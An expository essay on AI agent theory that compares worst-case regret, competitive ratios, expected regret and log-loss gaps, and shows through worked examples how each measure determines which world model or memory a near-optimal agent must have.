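# How the choice of near-optimality measure decides which internal structure an agent must have

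## Necessity theorems and four ways to measure near-optimality

A necessity theorem proves that any agent (a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) that performs at or above a given level must have a particular internal structure, such as a model of the environment or a memory that distinguishes certain situations. Many authors prefer the name selection theorem, because a process that selects agents for performance, such as evolution or neural network training, will also select for the structure. These theorems appeal to artificial intelligence researchers largely because they make it possible to infer something about the inside of a system from its performance alone.

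Few agents perform perfectly, so the useful theorems concern agents that fall a little short of the best achievable performance. To define "at least this well" for these agents, we have to combine their shortfalls on many tasks into one number. How we combine them determines much of what a theorem can prove, especially about rare situations.

Necessity theorems show that an agent must have a certain internal structure to perform well. They are the converse of older, more familiar sufficiency results. Control theorists have long known, for example, that an agent which sees only part of its surroundings can act optimally by keeping a belief state, a probability distribution over what the hidden part might be, and using it to choose actions. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, calls such results constructive because they show that an optimal controller can take this form, though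 one with nothing like beliefs might do just as well. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, trace the view that agents don't need world models to Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representation of it. The success of "model-free" systems, which learn to act without learning an explicit model, has seemed to support his view.

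*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves two results, for one class of decision problems, about an agent that must cope with many changes to its environment. An approximate causal model (which variables influence which, and with what probabilities) is enough to find good policies after each change. Conversely, good policies for a large enough set of changes determine an approximate causal model, and only this second result lets us infer an agent's structure from its performance.

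### The good regulator theorem and the constant policy

These results descend from work in 1970s cybernetics. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to change the status of model-making "from optional to compulsory", and hoped that a proof would give brain science a theoretical footing. In their set-up, a system is in some random state s, a regulator responds with r, and the two together determine an outcome z. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, gives the standard example of a thermostat, where s is the weather outside, r is the heating or cooling, and z is the room temperature. The regulator is successful if it makes the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how widely outcomes scatter, as small as possible.

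For the proof, suppose that the regulator's response to the same state s sometimes leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes to z₂. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common makes the distribution of outcomes more lopsided, which lowers its entropy. So the regulator was not optimal, and an optimal one must produce a single outcome for each state. It might still choose randomly between responses that all lead to that outcome. Conant and Ashby regard this randomness as needless complexity, and removing it leaves exactly one response for each state. The simplest optimal regulator is therefore a function from system states to responses, and they call such a function a model of the system.

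The title depends almost entirely on that last step, which fails. Erdogan (2021), in *good regulator theorem*, observes that this "model" is what reinforcement learning calls a policy, a rule for choosing actions. The theorem then reduces to the nearly trivial claim that states which need different actions must get different actions. Worse, the function may be constant, as Harwood points out. If a cellar stays at twelve degrees in any weather so long as nobody heats it, a thermostat that never switches on achieves zero entropy there without randomizing. It meets every condition of the theorem but carries no information about the weather.

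Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the proof gives the regulator a direct view of the system's state, so a regulator that merely copies the state to its output also counts as a model, however complicated the system is. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani concludes that the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle, a related result in control theory, provide no evidence that models are necessary, because their definition of a model covers systems that don't use one. On his account, a real model makes predictions that represent variables in the target system, in a form the agent can use.

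In their 1970 paper, Conant and Ashby considered three criteria of success: that every disturbance ends in a good outcome, that the root-mean-square error is small, or that the entropy is small. They chose entropy, partly because it works for outcomes that one can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl. They remarked that measures of scatter tend to agree, because an outcome that never varies has zero entropy and zero error. This is right for a perfect regulator, but an imperfect one can have a tiny root-mean-square error and still let one rare disturbance end badly every time it occurs. Conant and Ashby didn't have to address this difference because their theorem covered only exactly optimal regulators, but a theorem about nearly optimal agents must account for it.

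### Wentworth's programme

In Wentworth's repair, the regulator receives information in two stages. First it sees some data and may retain only a summary of it, M. Later data then determine which of many "games", or decision problems, it has to play. Suppose the games are varied enough that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different play in at least one of them. A summary that merged two such beliefs would make the regulator play worse in that game, so an optimal regulator's summary must distinguish them. If M must also hold as little information as possible, it contains nothing beyond the belief state and is equivalent to it, up to a choice of encoding. The constant policy is no longer optimal, because no single response is optimal in all the games. The recent theorems also require one agent to handle many possible tasks.

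Later that year Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, turned the idea into a research programme. He asked for theorems about the "type signature" of agents: what their goals and world models consist of, how these parts connect, and how they are embedded in the physical system that runs them. His examples included the good regulator theorem, his own repair of it, and the coherence theorems, under which any undominated strategy is equivalent to maximising expected utility. He hoped the programme would mainly help people understand human values and the goals that trained systems acquire by accident. He also urged others to apply existing theorems to real systems, see what goes wrong and fix it. His regulator result still assumed exact optimality, which is an obvious thing to fix.

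### Environment, policy, goal, memory

The theorems since 2024 share most of their vocabulary. An environment consists of states, actions and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to s′ at the next step. A goal is a condition that the course of events must satisfy. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a faulty machine, through a fixed series of steps, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The robot does best to weigh the difficulty of the repair against the chance of finding an engineer.

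An agent's policy takes the history so far and the current goal, and returns an action or a probability distribution over actions. The value V of a policy on a goal is the probability that it achieves the goal or, where rewards come in degrees, its expected total reward. V* is the value of the best possible policy.

Memory is what the agent retains of its history h. Formally, it is a function M = f(h), and the policy may depend on h only through M. If two histories have the same memory state, the agent must treat them alike, and is said to merge or alias them. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of the transition probabilities with bounded error, which is narrower than some uses of the term. A network that encodes only the current position of the pieces on a board would not have a world model in this sense, since it need not represent what any action would lead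 to.

### Two senses of "forced"

A theorem that an agent must have some structure can mean that an outsider could reconstruct that structure by querying the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues do this with either-or goals, without access to the agent's internals. They have the agent choose between two goals, one of which is met if a given transition happens at most k times in n attempts, and the other if it happens more often. A competent agent's choice shows which goal is more likely to be met. Repeating the query with different values of k locates the value at which the agent switches goals, which gives an estimate of the transition probability. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the procedure to agents that randomise.

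This establishes that the policy contains the information, but not how the policy chooses its actions. A lookup table listing a first action for every goal would contain a world model in this sense, and so would a network with no identifiable component that makes predictions.

"Forced" can also mean that the memory cannot merge certain histories. Suppose two histories call for different actions but leave the agent's memory in the same state. The agent then acts with the same probabilities after both, so it will often act wrongly after at least one of them. If the resulting loss exceeds what the performance standard allows, an agent that meets the standard must have different memory states for the two histories. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove such a result in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* for an agent that does not know which of several versions of its environment it is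 in, and Nayebi proves one for pairs of histories that end in the same observation. These results do concern the agent's internal state, but they show only that the memory states must differ, not how.

Neither sense implies the other. Yamin and colleagues stress that separate memory states do not make the transition probabilities decodable. To get decodability, they also assume that the memory is sufficient to predict values on a set of extra probe goals. Nayebi gives a similar counterexample. An agent betting on whether an event will occur should bet "yes" whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9, so even perfect bets don't reveal the exact probability. Conversely, the queries that recover a world model can depend only on the agent's first action, before it has any history to remember.

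### What a measure fixes

Every near-optimality measure involves three choices. One is how to compare the agent's value V with the best achievable value V*. The difference V* − V is the regret, and 1 − V/V* is the normalised regret. If the best policy succeeds 50% of the time and the agent succeeds 45% of the time, the agent's regret is 0.05 and its normalised regret is 0.1. Normalised regret is regret divided by V*, so the two differ more on harder goals, where V* is smaller.

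The measure also depends on how the shortfalls are combined. A mean weights each task's shortfall by the task's probability under an evaluation distribution, while a maximum is the shortfall on the worst task in a stated class, regardless of how often that task occurs.

Finally, performance may mean success at a task or accuracy of prediction. The usual score for prediction is log loss, which is −log₂ q bits when the predictor gave probability q to the actual outcome. The loss is one bit at even odds and grows without limit as q approaches zero. Even a predictor that knows the true probabilities incurs some loss when outcomes are random, so a fair comparison subtracts that loss. The average remainder equals an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the predicted distribution is from the true one.

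Four combinations matter most:

- Worst-case regret is the largest V* − V over every task or environment in the class.
- The competitive ratio is the smallest V/V* over the class. A guarantee of 1 − δ amounts to a normalised regret of at most δ on every task.
- Expected regret, or average-case regret, is the mean of V* − V, or of 1 − V/V*, over the evaluation distribution.
- The log-loss gap is the mean extra log loss of a predictor over the true conditional distribution.

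The recent theorems about agents fall under three of these headings. None of the five below uses a log-loss gap, which applies to predictors.

| Work | Shortfall | Combined by | Term for the standard | Structure forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | difference | maximum over changes to the environment | regret bound | causal model, by querying |
| Yamin and colleagues | difference | maximum over goals and versions of the environment | uniform near-optimality | memory that separates versions |
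| Richens and colleagues | ratio | maximum over goals up to a set depth | failure rate, regret bound | transition probabilities, by querying |
| Cifuentes | ratio | maximum over goals and starting states | δ-optimality | transition probabilities, by querying |
| Nayebi | ratio | mean over an evaluation distribution | average-case regret | transition probabilities by querying; memory that separates histories |

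Three of the five papers call their standard a regret bound, but each means something different by it. Richens and Everitt define regret as a loss of expected utility, which must stay small after every change. Richens and colleagues define a ratio that they describe as analogous to regret, and then call their bound on it a regret bound, but they report a mean in their experiments. Nayebi defines regret as both a ratio and an average. A reader who assumes that "low regret" means the same thing in each paper can easily credit a theorem with a conclusion that its own measure does not support.

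### A rare hidden fault

A small example shows how much the measures can differ. A machine starts each job either sound or, with probability 0.001, faulty. A warning light shows the machine's condition before work starts and then goes out, so the agent can use this information only by remembering it. The agent then chooses action L or action R. L succeeds with probability 0.9 if the machine is sound and 0.1 if it is faulty, and R has the reverse probabilities. An agent that remembers the light can succeed with probability 0.9 in either condition, so V* is 0.9 in both.

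An agent that stores nothing about the light and always plays L loses nothing when the machine is sound. When the machine is faulty, the agent succeeds with probability 0.1, so its regret in that case is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and its ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. Its expected regret is 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008.

The log-loss gap is measured on a predictor, which here forecasts whether L will succeed, again without regard to the condition. Its best single forecast is a success probability of 0.999 × 0.9 + 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.8992. This is almost exactly right for a sound machine, but for a faulty one its expected log loss is about 2.5 bits higher than that of the true probabilities. Since a fault has probability 0.001, the overall gap is about 0.0025 bits.

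Suppose the standard allows a shortfall of one per cent, or a hundredth of a bit. The forgetful agent meets it comfortably on expected regret, and the forgetful predictor on the log-loss gap. On worst-case regret and on the competitive ratio the agent fails by a wide margin. Randomising does not rescue it. The best it can do without memory is to play L and R equally often, which succeeds half the time in both conditions and leaves a worst-case regret of 0.4 and a ratio of 5/9. Any worst-case bound below 0.4, or any guaranteed ratio above 5/9, therefore forces the agent to store the condition. (The coin-tossing agent, incidentally, has an expected regret of 0.4, five hundred times that of the agent that always plays L.)

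A bound on expected regret can force the same memory, but here it must be below 0.0008. That is hard to check in practice, because a tester who only counted successes would need more than half a million jobs before a shortfall of that size was two standard errors from zero. The threshold also shrinks as the fault becomes rarer. For a rare fault of probability p, always playing L has an expected regret of 0.8p and a log-loss gap of roughly 2.5p bits. Both are therefore close to zero at one fault in a million jobs, while the 0.8 and the 1/9 do not depend on p.

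This assumes that the faulty machine is a separate task in the class. Yamin and colleagues set up their problem that way, with a value for each version of the environment and a bound that holds for every version. But V is an average over whatever chance remains within a task. If the fault is instead a random event within a single environment, the maximum is taken over only one task. The worst-case regret is then 0.0008, the competitive ratio is 0.8992/0.9, or about 0.999, and the agent that always plays L also meets those standards.

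## Worst-case regret: what a bound in every environment forces

A bound on worst-case regret holds in every environment of a class, even the rare ones. How much structure the bound forces an agent to have depends on which environments the class contains. Richens and Everitt use a very large class and recover nearly everything about the environment that matters to the agent's task.

### The task and its shifts

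Their decision task has three kinds of variable. Chance variables describe the environment and influence one another according to a causal graph. The agent sets a decision D after observing some or none of the chance variables. A utility U depends on D and on some of the chance variables. In one example, D is a doctor's choice whether to give a pain-relief drug. Two diseases, X and Y, change how well the drug works, but the doctor can't observe either directly. The utility is the relief minus a cost for using the drug.

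The environment may then change. A local intervention replaces a variable's value v with f(v), where f depends on v alone. Curing disease X is a local intervention because it sets X to "absent" whatever it was before. Moving an object in an image by a fixed distance and flipping a yes/no variable are also local interventions. Defining these changes doesn't require knowing the causal graph, which matters because the proof has to recover that graph. A mixture carries out one of several local interventions at random, with stated probabilities. A treatment that cures 70% of patients is a mixture of curing and doing nothing. Mixtures can produce any probability distribution over the chance variables.

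The premise is that the agent's regret is at most δ after every mixture of local interventions. The agent is told which shift has occurred and must respond without retraining. Telling it the shift strengthens the result, because an agent that had to work out the shift for itself would face a harder task and would need at least the same knowledge. Since the bound must hold for every mixture, it limits the maximum regret, which Nayebi describes as a much stronger assumption than a bound on an average.

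### Three theorems

The tasks must meet two conditions. First, the task must be unmediated, meaning that the decision doesn't affect any chance variable that influences the utility. Classifying an image qualifies, since the label doesn't change the image, but steering a robot does not. Second, no single policy can be optimal under every distribution of the chance variables. Without this condition, an agent could ignore every shift and still be optimal.

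For almost all tasks that meet these conditions, Richens and Everitt prove the following:

- Theorem 1: the optimal policies for all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of every variable upstream of the utility.
- Theorem 2: policies with regret at most δ determine an approximate causal model. The error in each conditional probability is zero at δ = 0 and grows linearly while δ is small. The recovered graph may lack some weak links.
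- Theorem 3: conversely, a causal model whose probabilities are all within ε of the truth is enough to find policies whose regret grows linearly in ε.

"Almost all" means that if we drew a task's probabilities and utilities at random from a smooth distribution, the probability of drawing an exception would be zero. Exceptions do exist, though. Suppose that X sets only the variance of Y, and that the utility is D + Y. Changing X then leaves the expected utility the same. Regret compares expected utilities, so no bound on it could force the agent to keep track of X. Such exceptions can still arise in practice, because people design systems with exact symmetries and exact zeros.

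The theorem also applies only to what is upstream of the utility, so it does not cover a side effect that never affects the agent's utility, however much that side effect matters to anyone else.

### Finding the switch point

The proof recovers the environment's probabilities from the points at which the agent changes its mind. Take two interventions, I and J. Under I, action a beats action b by Δ₁ in expected utility, and under J, b beats a by Δ₂. Now mix them, with I occurring with probability q and J with probability 1 − q. Expected utility is linear in q, so the advantage of a over b is

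qΔ₁ − (1 − q)Δ₂ = q(Δ₁ + Δ₂) − Δ₂.

This equals zero at q* = Δ₂/(Δ₁ + Δ₂). An optimal agent plays b below q* and a above it, so an outsider can find q* by querying the agent at many values of q. If J fixes every chance variable at a known value, the outsider can calculate Δ₂ from the utility function, which the proof assumes is known, and then calculate Δ₁ = Δ₂(1 − q*)/q*. Mixtures are necessary because the agent's choice under I alone would show only which action is better, not by how much.

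*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives an example in which the agent earns 1 if its decision matches a binary variable A, and 0 otherwise. A equals 0 with probability 0.7 when another variable B is 0, and with probability 0.1 when B is 1. Let I set B to 0, so that deciding 0 beats deciding 1 by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Let J set A to 1, so that deciding 1 beats deciding 0 by 1. An optimal agent switches at q* = 1/1.4 = 5/7. An outsider who observes this switch point can recover Δ₁ = 0.4, and then the probability 0.7. Repeating this with B set to 1 gives 0.1. Since the two probabilities differ, B must influence A.

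The general proof starts with the variables that directly affect the utility, then moves to their causes, and so on, holding the other variables fixed where necessary.

An imperfect agent makes the switch point less exact. If its regret may be as large as δ, it can play either action wherever the advantage lies between −δ and δ. The advantage changes by Δ₁ + Δ₂ for each unit of q, so this happens whenever q is within δ/(Δ₁ + Δ₂) of q*. The switch point is therefore blurred over an interval of width

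2δ/(Δ₁ + Δ₂).

Substituting this into the formula for Δ₁ gives an error of about δ(1 + Δ₁/Δ₂), which is linear in δ. In the example, a regret bound of 0.05 allows the agent to switch anywhere between 0.679 and 0.75, so the outsider's estimate of the 0.7 probability could be anywhere from 0.667 to 0.737.

This imprecision can hide weak causal links. Suppose B changed the probability of A = 0 only from 0.70 to 0.69. An agent that ignored B and always used 0.695 would misjudge the advantage by at most 0.01, so it would never lose more than 0.01 after any shift. A regret bound of 0.05 therefore doesn't require the agent to represent the link. Richens and Everitt include an arrow in the recovered graph only when the error intervals for two settings of the cause do not overlap. The graph then contains no false arrows, but it can omit links whose effect is about the size of δ.

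Causes that barely affect the decision are also hard to estimate accurately. To estimate the probabilities of a remote variable, the procedure divides by how much that variable changes the advantage of one action over another. When that change is tiny, even a small regret leaves a large error in the estimate. The bound therefore forces a model whose accuracy depends on what matters for one particular utility function.

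### The simulated agents

To see how quickly accuracy falls as regret rises, Richens and Everitt generated 1,000 random environments, each with a two-way decision and two hidden binary variables, one causing the other. They expressed the regret bound as a fraction of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift. With a bound of 30%, their procedure found the correct causal direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. Errors seemed to grow less than proportionally with regret.

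The simulated agents chose at random whenever both decisions met the regret bound. Their mistakes therefore fell on both sides of the true switch point and largely cancelled out when the procedure averaged over many queries. An agent that always favoured the same action could have the same regret but yield a worse estimate. A trained network might well err in that systematic way, so the 90% figure is probably optimistic for real systems. The theorem's error bounds allow for systematic errors.

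The premise is also hard to satisfy. An agent trained only on observed pairs of X and Y generally can't learn whether X causes Y or Y causes X. By Theorem 2, no learning method could then guarantee low regret after every shift without further assumptions. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the problem of adapting to new conditions. They expect that agents robust to fewer shifts have learned correspondingly less of the causal model, but they don't prove which parts such agents learn.

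### Decisions that change the environment

Most agents of practical interest do affect their surroundings. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to such cases, including those with several agents and those where an agent makes a sequence of decisions with only partial information. It also identifies conditions under which one robust agent's behaviour is enough to recover the full causal model and to derive optimal policies for the other agents.

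The workshop version gives a sprinkler example. The agent knows the month, which affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler can make the grass wet. The utility rewards wet grass but penalises using the sprinkler. Unlike the doctor's drug in the earlier example, the sprinkler changes a variable that the utility depends on.

In the workshop version, Ceriscioli and Mohan's extension relies on three assumptions: policies are exactly optimal, part of the causal graph is given, and we already know the probabilities governing the variables that the decision affects directly. In the sprinkler example, we would have to know beforehand how likely the grass is to be wet for each combination of sprinkler and rain. The procedure then recovers the rest of the model. This is a significant restriction for someone who hopes to learn what an agent believes about the consequences of its own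 actions, because the immediate consequences are among the inputs.

### When the agent isn't told where it is

In all these results, the agent receives a description of the shift. Yamin and colleagues remove this description, so the agent has to infer from its own experience which version of the environment it is in.

Their theorem concerns pairs of versions that call for different actions in the same state. Four quantities determine how strongly a regret bound applies there:

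- ρ is a lower bound on the probability that a near-optimal agent reaches the state at the relevant time.
- γ is the discount factor, by which each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward.
- T is the latest step at which the agent reaches the state.
- ε_gap is the least amount by which a right action beats a wrong one.

If the agent's regret is below ½ργ^T ε_gap for every goal in every version, the probability distribution of its memory when it reaches that state must differ between the two versions.

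The proof quantifies the earlier argument about merged histories. Suppose the agent reaches the decision point with probability at least ρ and then takes a wrong action with probability w. Each wrong action loses at least ε_gap, and discounting multiplies that loss by at least γ^T, so the agent's regret is at least wργ^T ε_gap. If its memory had the same distribution in both versions, it would choose each action with the same probability in both. But the right actions in one version are wrong in the other, so the two values of w add up to at least 1, and one of them is at least ½. The agent's regret in that version is then at least ½ργ^T ε_gap, which contradicts the bound.

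The threshold varies enormously with the numbers:

| Reach probability ρ | Steps T | Value gap ε_gap | Regret below which memory must separate the versions (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.0023 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.0015 |

The theorem also gives a minimum distance between the two memory distributions. With the values in the first row and a regret of 0.05, their total variation distance must be at least 0.75, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

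### The fork in the corridor

Yamin and colleagues tested this in ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork with one arm going up and the other going down. The agent knows which end it has to reach, but not whether its "up" and "down" controls work normally or in reverse.

Each type of agent was trained eight times. A network without memory reached the correct end in 19% of tests. A network that received its last three observations and the two actions between them reached it in 88%. Recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from step to step, reached it in 75% to 78%. A network without memory that received information about how the controls worked reached it every time.

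A deterministic agent without memory can succeed in at most half the cases, since the same choice at the fork is right under one set of controls and wrong under the other. Yamin and colleagues attribute the even lower score of 19% to contradictory training signals, which often left the agent dithering at the fork until time ran out. The recurrent agents' failures probably reflect training difficulties too, since a recurrent network that was told how the controls worked still succeeded only 78% of the time.

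Yamin and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to read the state of the controls from each network's internal activity at the fork. When the agents first arrived, the classifier did no better than chance for any of them. Once an agent had entered an arm and come back, the classifier was 97% to 100% accurate for agents with memory and still at chance for those without.

This is good evidence that agents store useful information, but it isn't quite a test of the theorem. An optimal agent visits the fork only once, so the theorem applies to the first visit. Memory can't help at that point, because nothing in the corridor reveals how the controls work. Yet regret is measured against a policy that suits the actual controls. With ForkWorld's step penalty of 0.01 and discount factor of 0.99, a wrong first step into an arm lowers the return by about 0.04, since the agent can turn round. An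 agent that guesses evenly therefore loses nearly 0.02 on average under either set of controls, and no agent can guarantee a smaller loss. The theorem's threshold in ForkWorld is only about 0.01, so no agent can meet its premise there, and the theorem doesn't predict the separation that appeared on later visits.

A worst-case bound can thus be unattainable however competent the agent is. In the earlier example of the faulty machine, the warning light came on before the agent had to choose, so remembering it was enough. When the evidence arrives only after the choice, even an ideal learner has some regret against an informed benchmark.

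### A maximum that still contains an average

The threshold includes the factor ρ because a policy's value is still an average within each version of the environment, as it was when the machine's fault was a random event inside a single task. Suppose the agent reaches the critical state in one episode out of a thousand, and the other numbers are those in the first row of the table. It could take the wrong action there every time and add less than 0.0005 to its regret. A tester who required regret below 0.001 in every version would accept this agent.

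Richens and Everitt avoid much of this problem because their class includes environments produced by interventions that set a variable to any value with certainty. One such intervention can give every patient a disease that normally affects one in a million, and the agent's regret must still be at most δ. Cifuentes takes the maximum over starting states as well, which similarly allows an episode to begin in a state the agent would seldom reach.

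Worst-case regret constrains behaviour in a rare state only to the extent that some environment in the class makes that state common. This is easy to overlook because "worst case" sounds like it covers everything that could go wrong.

### The hardest distribution

Worst-case and average regret are more closely related than they seem. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, connects them when there are finitely many policies and environments and the agent may pick its policy by lottery. Write R(π, e) for the regret of policy π in environment e, and μ for a probability distribution over environments. Then

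min over π of max over e of R(π, e) = max over μ of min over π of the μ-average of R(π, e).

In words, the best achievable worst-case regret equals the best achievable average regret under the hardest distribution. The average regret can't be the larger of the two, because an average never exceeds a maximum. The nontrivial part of the theorem is that the two are equal for some distribution.

In the faulty-machine example, an agent that forgets the warning light can reduce its worst-case regret to 0.4 at best, by playing L and R equally often. Now suppose that faults occur with probability p and we measure average regret instead. The best forgetful agent always plays the action that suits the more common condition, so its average regret is 0.8 times the smaller of p and 1 − p. This is largest at p = ½, where it is also 0.4.

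We can use this to translate between necessity theorems. The smallest worst-case regret achievable by agents that lack some structure, such as a memory of the light, is the threshold below which that structure becomes necessary. The minimax theorem, applied only to these agents, shows that a bound on average regret has exactly the same threshold for some evaluation distribution. In tasks with many steps, however, an agent that picks a policy at random has to remember which one it picked. This memory carries no information about the environment, but a theorem about agents with no memory at all would have to exclude it.

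The translation doesn't work for every distribution. When faults were rare, always playing L had a tiny average regret but a worst-case regret of 0.8. Under the hardest distribution, where faults and sound machines are equally common, always playing L has an average regret of 0.4, the lowest of any forgetful agent, but its worst-case regret is still 0.8. A low enough average under the hardest distribution can prove that the agent has the structure, but it doesn't guarantee regret that low in every environment.

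The hardest distribution is also difficult to choose in practice, because it depends on which structure the agent might lack. A tester who suspects that an agent ignores the warning light can make half the test machines faulty, but one who has never thought of the fault has no reason to. A worst-case bound would cover the fault anyway, as long as the class included a faulty machine.

### Policy and mechanism

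Richens and Everitt conclude that a robust agent must have learned a causal model, but the main objection is that their theorems concern only what the agent does. *proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model*, an online guide to the proof, states that the only undetermined part of the network is the probabilities of the agent's decision given what it observes. The agent is a single node in the diagram, so the theorems don't distinguish a causal model from the kind of lookup table described earlier. The coherence theorems have a similar limitation, because we can construct a utility function from an agent's consistent choices without showing that the agent computes one.

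This objection is right against strong readings of the title *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. In their formal statement, Richens and Everitt make the more careful claim that the policy is "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model. But there are several replies to the objection.

An agent needs the information in the recovered model to meet a tight regret bound, so the model is more than a convenient description. Richens and colleagues point out that one could assign a world model and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random, which doesn't show that acting at random requires a world model. But a random policy would fail a tight regret bound, and the model recovered from a policy that meets the bound must be close to the actual environment.

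Some mechanisms are also more plausible than others because they need less storage. An environment might have ten binary variables, each with at most two direct causes and four possible local interventions: leave it alone, set it to 0, set it to 1 or flip it. There are then 4¹⁰, or just over a million, combined interventions, not counting mixtures of them. An agent could store a separate response for every combination and mixture, but a causal model of the environment needs at most 40 probabilities. It would be surprising if a network of limited size met the bound without exploiting some of this regularity, but this is only a plausibility argument, and the network could exploit the regularity in a form that we wouldn't recognise as a model.

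A theorem can prove something about an agent's internals only if it assumes something about them. Yamin and colleagues make a weak assumption, that the agent's past can affect its actions only through a memory state, and derive a conclusion about that memory. Experiments can go further. Richens and Everitt cite work by Li and colleagues (2022) on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered it, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training distribution. This is direct evidence that the network used the representation, and querying its policy could not have provided it.

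How much the objection matters depends on where we want to predict the agent's behaviour. Two agents with the same policy after every shift in the class behave identically there, whatever their internal mechanisms. The mechanisms matter outside the class, for example when the agents are given a new goal. By Theorem 3, an agent that plans with a causal model could use the same model to pursue any other utility that depends on the same variables. An agent that had only stored the right switch points for its old goal could not, even though an outsider could work out from those switch points what it should do under the new one.

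## Competitive ratios: guarantees that still bind when success is unlikely

Competitive ratios come from the study of online algorithms, which must respond to each request before the next one arrives. Sleator and Tarjan (1985), in *Amortized Efficiency of List Update and Paging Rules*, studied programs that keep items in a list and search it from the front, so finding the item in position i takes i units of work. After each search, the program may rearrange the list to make later searches faster. The move-to-front rule moves the item just found to the front. They proved that, starting from an empty list, this rule never requires more than twice as much work as any other rule, even one designed with full knowledge of the requests. A ratio suits this problem because total work grows with the number of requests, so no fixed difference would be a sensible standard for both ten requests and ten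 million.

The transpose rule, which moves a requested item forward by only one place, had looked better on average. The computer scientist Ronald Rivest had shown that if requests are independent, the expected number of items examined per search in the long run is no higher for transpose than for move-to-front. But suppose the requests alternate between the last two items in a list of 1,000. Each search swaps the two, so the next request is always for the item in last place. Transpose therefore examines all 1,000 items every time, while move-to-front soon examines only 2. Sleator and Tarjan report that move-to-front also does much better in practice, probably because real requests tend to come in clusters.

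Theorems about agents count successes rather than costs. The ratio is then V/V*, which is at most 1, and higher is better.

### From ratios to differences and back

If an agent guarantees a ratio of 1 − δ, V is at least (1 − δ)V*, so its regret V* − V is at most δV*. When V is a probability of success, V* can't exceed 1, so the regret is never more than δ. On hard goals, where V* is small, the regret must be much less than δ.

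The conversion in the other direction is weaker. A regret of at most δ guarantees a ratio of only 1 − δ/V*, which is no guarantee once V* is as small as δ. For example, if even the best policy achieves a goal only once in 10,000 attempts, then V* = 0.0001, and an agent with a regret bound of 0.01 may fail every time. With a guaranteed ratio of 0.99, the agent must succeed with probability at least 0.000099, so its regret is at most one in a million.

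This strictness makes the ratio hard to check. With the test used for the faulty machine, detecting a shortfall of one in a million would take about 400 million attempts.

A ratio of successes is also much less strict about rare failures than about rare successes. Suppose the best policy fails once in a million attempts and the agent fails once in a hundred. The agent's ratio is still about 0.99, although it fails 10,000 times as often as the best policy. A ratio of costs, with each failure costing 1, would be 10,000, so it is strict about rare failures. Sleator and Tarjan use this form, while the recent theorems use the ratio of successes.

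### At most k successes, or more than k

The "regret bound" of Richens and colleagues is a bound on a ratio of success probabilities. For every goal up to a certain depth, their agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals the agent must meet in sequence.

Their Theorem 1 applies to environments with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the transition probabilities never change and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state and doesn't randomise. Let p be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. To estimate p, an outsider uses the either-or goals described earlier. In full, the agent can achieve each one in either of two ways:

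- take action a first, and then make the transition to s′ at most k times in m tries
- take a different action b first, and then make the transition more than k times in m tries.

For each try, the agent has to go to s and take action a there. It has no deadline and can always get back to s, so the journeys don't affect its chance of success. The number of successful transitions, X, then follows the binomial distribution, in which exactly r successes have probability

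P(X = r) = m!/(r!(m − r)!) × pʳ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ʳ.

The agent's first action commits it to either "more than k" or "at most k". The first option is better when k is small, and the second is better when k is large. An optimal agent switches at the median of X, which is within one of mp. If p is 0.3 and the agent gets 50 tries, it switches at k = 15, so the outsider's estimate is 15/50, which equals p. In general, the error for an optimal agent is on the order of 1/m.

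A nearly optimal agent may sometimes choose the less likely option. The probabilities of the two options add up to 1, so a ratio of at least 1 − δ means that the chosen option has a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which is 0.474 for δ = 0.1. Since X seldom falls far from mp, the switch must happen fairly close to mp. A standard inequality (the one-sided Chebyshev inequality) puts it within √(mp(1 − p)/(1 − δ)) of mp. Each try consists of two subgoals and the first action adds one more, so the goal depth is n = 2m + 1. Dividing by m and writing the result in terms of n gives the theorem's bound on the error of the outsider's estimate p̂:

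|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

When δ is small and n is large, the error is smaller still, on the order of δ/√n + 1/n.

The theorem holds for any δ below 1. Even an agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) must encode a probability of ½ to within 0.05 if it meets that standard on goals of depth 2,001. With 1,000 tries, moving k away from the median soon makes the less likely option less than a tenth as likely as the other, so the agent can no longer choose it.

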